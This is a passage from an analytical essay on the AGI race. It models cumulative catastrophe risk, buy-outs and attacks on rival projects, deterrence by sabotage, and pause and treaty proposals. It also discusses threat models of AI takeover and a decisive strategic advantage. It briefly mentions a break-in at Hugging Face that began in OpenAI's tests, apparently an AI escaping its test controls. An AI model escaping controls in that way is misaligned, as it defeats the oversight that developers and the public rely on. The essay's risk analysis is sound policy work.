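Extra speed lowers total risk only if accident rates rise less than proportionally and launch risk doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain. The remaining risk then depends largely on whether the losers stop adding hazard.

If A, B and C all double their speed with unchanged accident rates, the risk before the first finish falls from 20 to 11.1 percent. Now suppose that the two losers carry on for another 24 months at 0.5 percent a month each. They add 0.24 to H, and the chance of getting through both periods is

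0.889 × e^(−0.24) = 0.699

The total risk is therefore 30.1 percent. The table compares this with other cases, leaving out launch risk.

| What the two losers do | Original speed | Speed doubled | Speed and accident rates doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at the first finish | 20% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Carry on for 24 months | 37.1% | 30.1% | 50.5% |
| Carry on until each finishes | 48.8% | 29.8% | 48.8% |

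If accident rates don't rise, finishing faster lowers the cumulative risk whether or not the losers stop. But a fast finish after which the losers keep going carries a 30.1 percent risk, compared with 20 percent for a slow finish after which they stop. If A's hurry is the reason its rivals refuse to stop, it adds more risk than it removes once they have continued for about ten and a half months.

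When the losers carry on for a fixed 24 months, doubling both speed and accident rates raises the risk from 37.1 to 50.5 percent instead of leaving it unchanged, because the losers spend the same amount of time at the higher accident rate. Doubling the speed is then safer only if accident rates rise by less than about 30 percent.

If the winner's launch risk is 10 percent, the total risk rises from 30.1 to 37.1 percent. If both losers also launch at the end of the 24 months, with the same launch risk, the total is 49 percent. In Gan's simulation with a foreign follower, the risk of racing at full speed is also much higher if the danger lasts until both countries finish.

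The danger may continue after someone wins the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if the first AGI is well aligned, a more powerful successor might not be, or someone might misuse the technology years later. People could also gradually hand over power to AI systems, even if each system did what its owners wanted. Gan would reply that a trustworthy AI can help align its successors, but that does not address misuse or the gradual handover of power.

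### How to make rivals stop

A government could order the losing developers in its own country to stop, but foreign rivals would have to agree to stop, or be paid or forced to.

Aschenbrenner prefers an agreement, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and the spread of the technology. He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead within months. During the Cold War, by contrast, both sides still had thousands of nuclear weapons after they agreed to reductions, so neither could gain much by secretly building more.

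The weakness of this plan is that China would have to trust the United States to keep its promise, with no way to enforce it once the United States had the overwhelming advantage that Aschenbrenner predicts. China might therefore prefer to act before that point. Aschenbrenner sees this danger, and one purpose of his offer is to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage.

Payment might work better between companies. Once A has finished, B and C can no longer win the main prize, so A could probably buy them out for less. But A might have many more than two rivals to buy out. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Generous payments might also attract new entrants hoping to be bought out.

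Buying out or merging every rival would also give a few people a great deal of power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, making a coup much easier. They add that an enemy could more easily destroy a highly centralised project in a single attack.

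Ending the race by force would require what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could provide such an advantage over a nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

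The winner's lead may also be too small to let it dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Followers can stay close by copying the leader's models or stealing them. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined operation by a leading state.

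An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace, could produce a bigger lead. But Katzke and Futerman argue that such rapid progress leaves very little time to develop ways of controlling the resulting systems. The winner would also have to let a barely tested system attack other countries' computers or weapons. The launch risk is therefore highest under the same conditions that make force most likely to succeed.

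### Attacks near the finish

A rival that expects to lose has to act before the winner finishes, because it may be unable to afterwards. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would see the leading project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war small. They note that in one war game about such a race, the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

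A leader could hope to avoid this in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It might hide its progress, but a project of this size needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity, which are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time for safety.

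This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the two-year lead that would allow time for safety work is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack. Spying doesn't solve the problem, since rivals who can steal the leader's work will keep up and erase the lead, while those who can't will have more reason to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this danger as a deterrent, under the name mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to dominance, by covert sabotage if possible, then by open cyberattack, and by physical attack as a last resort. If everyone believed the threats, nobody would try to finish alone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead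 in AI into permanent dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such a standoff to be temporary at best. Better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to manage without giant data centres, leaving attackers no obvious target. If cyberdefences improve first, missiles may be the only credible threat, and a government might fire them at a data centre it wrongly suspected. The standoff also prolongs exposure to the risks of existing systems. If A, B and C together keep adding a 1.5 percent risk of catastrophe each month while deterrence stops anyone from finishing, the risk is 16 percent for each year the standoff lasts.

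Rendall and colleagues note several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

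Even a modest risk of war could cancel the safety gained from a faster race. If doubling the speed of the three-developer race creates a 10 percent risk of a catastrophic war near the finish, the chance of getting through the race safely falls from 88.9 to 80 percent, the same as at the original speed.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), analysts at the research organisation RAND, would rather reduce this danger directly than change the speed of the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. These measures could lower the hazard of both short and long races.

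### If the rival might race anyway

Advocates of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In their example, a country's payoff is 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other country will also hold back is more than one in nine.

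Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the same order, which raise the threshold to one in three. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously. Still, the comparison shows that calling the race a trust dilemma doesn't settle how much trust countries need. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is less optimistic. Its model suggests that countries will have reason to accelerate until they have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

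Katzke and Futerman concede that fear can make racing rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. But if the American project also has more than an 11 percent chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, holding back is safer.

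It also matters whether China is racing at all. AI companies are plainly competing, but Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the American and Chinese governments are in a race to superintelligence. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They fear that American talk of a race could cause the two governments to start racing.

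Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. In the three-developer example, speed would help a little. If only A doubles its speed and the losers carry on for 24 months, the risk falls from 37.1 to 33.8 percent, provided that A has no more accidents than before. An extra launch risk of 5 percent would cancel the gain. If B and C respond by doubling their speed too, the risk is 30.1 percent if none of the three has more accidents, and 50.5 percent if all three accident rates double.

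## Proposals for a universal pause

A developer that stops alone becomes less likely to win the race. In the three-developer example, suppose that each developer's monthly hazard of 0.5 percent consists of 0.1 percentage points of state hazard and 0.4 points of step hazard. If A stops for a year while B and C continue, A removes its step hazard for that year, but its state hazard remains because its existing systems stay in use. The risk of a catastrophe before anyone finishes rises slightly, from 20 to 20.7 percent, because the race lasts longer. A's chance of winning falls from 26.7 to 14.5 percent.

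If all three stop, step hazard falls to zero at once and nobody loses ground. The existing systems still produce a total hazard of 0.3 percent a month, which adds 0.036 to H over 12 months, a risk of 3.5 percent. The pause lowers total risk only if the resumed race is safe enough to make up for that:

0.965 × (1 − risk of the resumed race) > 0.8

The risk of the resumed race therefore has to fall from 20 to below 17.1 percent. If the developers' speed doesn't change, their accident rates have to fall by about 18 percent. Gan estimates that a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of later hazard, which would bring the total risk, including the risk during the pause, down to about 11 percent. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the pause would raise the total to 21.3 percent.

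The risk during the pause depends on how much of the danger comes from existing systems. If they produced half of the original hazard instead of a fifth, a 12-month pause would carry a risk of 8.6 percent, and the risk of the resumed race would have to fall below 12.5 percent. Developers could reduce the risk during the pause by taking their most dangerous systems out of use, but a rule that only bans training wouldn't require that.

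A pause can also be worthwhile because it makes the launch safer. If the launch risk is 10 percent and existing systems carry a risk of 0.3 percent a month, a 12-month pause that had no effect on the race itself would break even if it cut the launch risk to 6.7 percent.

### When to pause

A constant state hazard does not account for existing systems becoming more dangerous as they become more capable. In Gan's takeoff model, state hazard is about 0.2 percent a month at the start, but a lab that stopped just before the end would face a risk of more than 40 percent in the first month of its pause.

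To separate the effect of exposure from the effect of learning, Gan considers a case in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H while the lab waits, but reduces the amount added later by 0.201.

The reduction in risk comes from compute, which quadruples during the year, so the lab resumes research at twice the speed and spends less time at the more dangerous levels. This reduction is about the same whenever the pause begins, but the risk during the pause rises with the capability of the existing systems. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a later pause raises the total risk if nobody learns anything during it.

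If compute stopped growing too, an early pause without learning would add its 0.028 to the cumulative hazard with no offsetting reduction. The reduction also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, the rush after the pause could cancel the benefit. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

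If safety research works, the best time for a pause depends on how well early knowledge carries over to later systems. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which the lab moves its capability research compute into safety research, then follows its original path a year late. A pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later date does better. But if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start moves to month 9.2 of the 18-month takeoff. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

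A short pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7 if labs put the spare compute into safety research. If they use it all to serve customers, safety research slows down and the cutoff is month 14.8.

### Why an agreement can weaken with time

In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leading country can pause alone for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A mutual pause can last longer. If all danger ends when the first country finishes, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the total risk from 80 to 27 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, even a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

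The countries also have to keep the agreement for that long. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader's response window is the time it has to discover the breach and restart before the follower catches up. This window is 12 months at the start of the pause. Because the follower's compute keeps growing, a secret programme that starts later can close the same capability gap sooner.

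Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater within the window, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so it is no better than complying. As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that 32 percent chance, and each country's share of the cost rises.

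| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough inspection | Gain from cooperating instead of racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Cooperation is possible until month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months and inspection costs as much as the countries gain from it. After that, inspection could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

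That date changes a lot with the assumptions. Halving the cost of inspection extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the date moves to month 14.8. If a secret programme in the leading country would also speed up as compute grows, the date can move to month 12.4. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the original inspection cost. If the countries also agree to match each other's safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation becomes more valuable and extends to month 25.5.

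Gan's payoffs are invented, and they count catching up with the leader's frozen systems as a decisive victory, even though the leader could still finish first after the pause in his calibration. He also tests the model with the risks from his own simulations, where a race has an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart the race during the first six months, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

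I put little weight on these dates, but the reason the window shrinks doesn't depend on the payoffs. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, cheating gets faster. Limiting compute growth would slow this and reduce the rush when the pause ends.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Even a perfectly enforced pause does harm that the models so far leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence, if it goes well, to prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, these deaths accumulate during a delay much as state hazard does, but they are individual deaths rather than the extinction of humanity.

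Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

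That compares launching now with never launching. To find the best date, let m₀ be the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the present launch risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Then

best waiting time = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to several cases.

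| Launch risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the launch risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. Fast safety work soon removes most of the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary, and if the work is very slow, many people would die before it reduced the risk much.

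How long to wait depends heavily on whose interests are counted. In an earlier example, the launch risk started at 20 percent and fell by 10 percent a year. A civilisation that wanted only to survive would wait about 30 years, until the risk was about 1 percent. For the same technology, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months, after which the risk would still be almost 19 percent.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have a system capable of AGI but haven't yet deployed it widely, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Once the easy problems run out, he expects progress to return to its earlier pace for several years and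 finally become very slow.

The best pause therefore begins when AGI is ready and usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of his cases, hurrying to reach AGI is also worthwhile. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be shorter if the system keeps passing tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

This seems to conflict with Gan's result that a pause is usually safest at the start. Part of the explanation is that Gan's lab keeps its most advanced system in use during the pause. Bostrom's developers hold theirs back and study it under controlled conditions, which should produce much less state hazard if the controls work. Developers can't assume they will, since the break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's tests. Bostrom also notes that nearly finished systems might make the world more dangerous, which would be a reason to keep the pause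 short.

### Replies to Bostrom

Many people who worry about extinction care most about the future generations who would never exist. Bostrom deliberately leaves those generations out of his paper and plans to consider them in later work. He acknowledges that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces existential risk, as he argued in 2003. The paper therefore doesn't show that a short pause is best for humanity as a whole.

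People who care only about those now alive can question the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison would fall from 97 to 33 percent. Many people would also refuse to risk the life they have for a small chance of a very long one. Bostrom tests a version in which extra years become less valuable as life gets longer, and finds that the best waiting times increase, but not dramatically.

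People's interests also conflict in ways that the average does not show. Someone who is old or seriously ill may have no other chance of survival and can reasonably prefer an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier date. But a launch would impose the same risk on everyone, including those who would have chosen to wait.

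Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the risk is above 97 percent, which is high enough for Bostrom's comparison to support a ban. If safety work also achieves almost nothing, the best choice in his timing model is never to launch.

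### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, where outsiders would know less about it. Developers might also move to less scrupulous countries or continue in secret. A temporary pause could become permanent, especially if an international authority blocked development everywhere. The surveillance needed to enforce it might also help a future government become totalitarian.

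He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause voluntarily and use up its lead. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks today's leads are only a few months. If rivals are level and there is no lead to use, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

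### A ban without an end date

Yudkowsky and Soares propose something much stricter in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom summarises it, governments would enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. The treaty establishing the ban would have no time limit. Bostrom has the impression that Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with the help of a team of genetically enhanced geniuses.

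A ban that long is safe only if existing systems are almost harmless or governments remove them. If the hazard from these systems stayed at 0.3 percent a month, the risk over 30 years would be 66 percent. Supporters of a ban often think the monthly hazard is close to zero. One of them, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, would let companies keep selling today's widely used models because these probably couldn't contribute to a loss of human control. On that view, a long pause would add little risk.

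### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments. According to Gan's summary, the two countries instead agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI advance to the level of top human experts, pause development there in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Both declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only where inspectors can check it.

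The five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, and longer than the 31.8 months he gets with cheaper inspection. He modeled a 36-month pause that begins at a lower level of capability, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But the scenario also lets computing power keep growing while holding back better algorithms, and growing compute is what shortens the response window.

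The pause would also come at the level where Gan's takeoff period ends and state hazard is highest. If safety research began in 2029 and continued at Gan's usual rate, the risk from the five-year pause would be about 6 percent under his formulas. If the research were half as productive, the risk would be about 93 percent. Both figures assume the systems stay in use. In the less productive case, the countries would have to switch them off or stop at a lower level.

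Some readers think the plan relies too much on controlling data centres. One commenter on the announcement fears that researchers will publish an algorithm efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposes making it a crime to share such knowledge. The project answers that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant points out that if the US and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, each could use it without the other knowing. Inspectors who count chips would then have little chance of catching a cheater in time.

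Another commenter proposes restricting the supply of compute, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. This fits Gan's model better, since the response window would shrink more slowly. The scenario also includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which the project says might be better than Plan A.

### Calls for pacing from the companies

Few company leaders have proposed an unconditional pause. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei supported a pause if their competitors joined. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown if companies elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's condition as a simultaneous, verified halt by the leading laboratories in several countries,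 including the United States and China. These conditions for starting a pause do not specify how long it would last.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The statement does not itself pause development, but a government would need such tools to enforce a pause, even if everyone wanted one.

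Amodei (2026) went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He says progress "will still seem fast". Gan reads the proposal as a way to gain a year or two for safety research and testing.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has a commercial interest in slowing everyone down. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to let someone else set the pace and check that the leader follows it too.

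The main proposals differ in what they stop and in what would allow development to resume.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and algorithm research | No limit | No fixed date |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Development beyond the level of top human experts | 2035 to 2040 | The agreed restart |
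| Bostrom | Full deployment of a finished AGI | Usually months to a few years | Good test results, or little left to gain from waiting |
| Amodei | Nothing stops, but capabilities improve more slowly | Perhaps a year or two of extra time | Depends on whether safety work keeps up |

### Steps since September

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a universal pause. In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also included a channel for discussing incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House Accord, signed a few days later, sets no limit on speed and no penalties.

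In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

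None of these agreements would stop a company or country from training a stronger system. If the two governments ever agreed to a pause, the incident channel might still help them settle a suspected breach quickly. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding shortens the period of possible cooperation by about four months.
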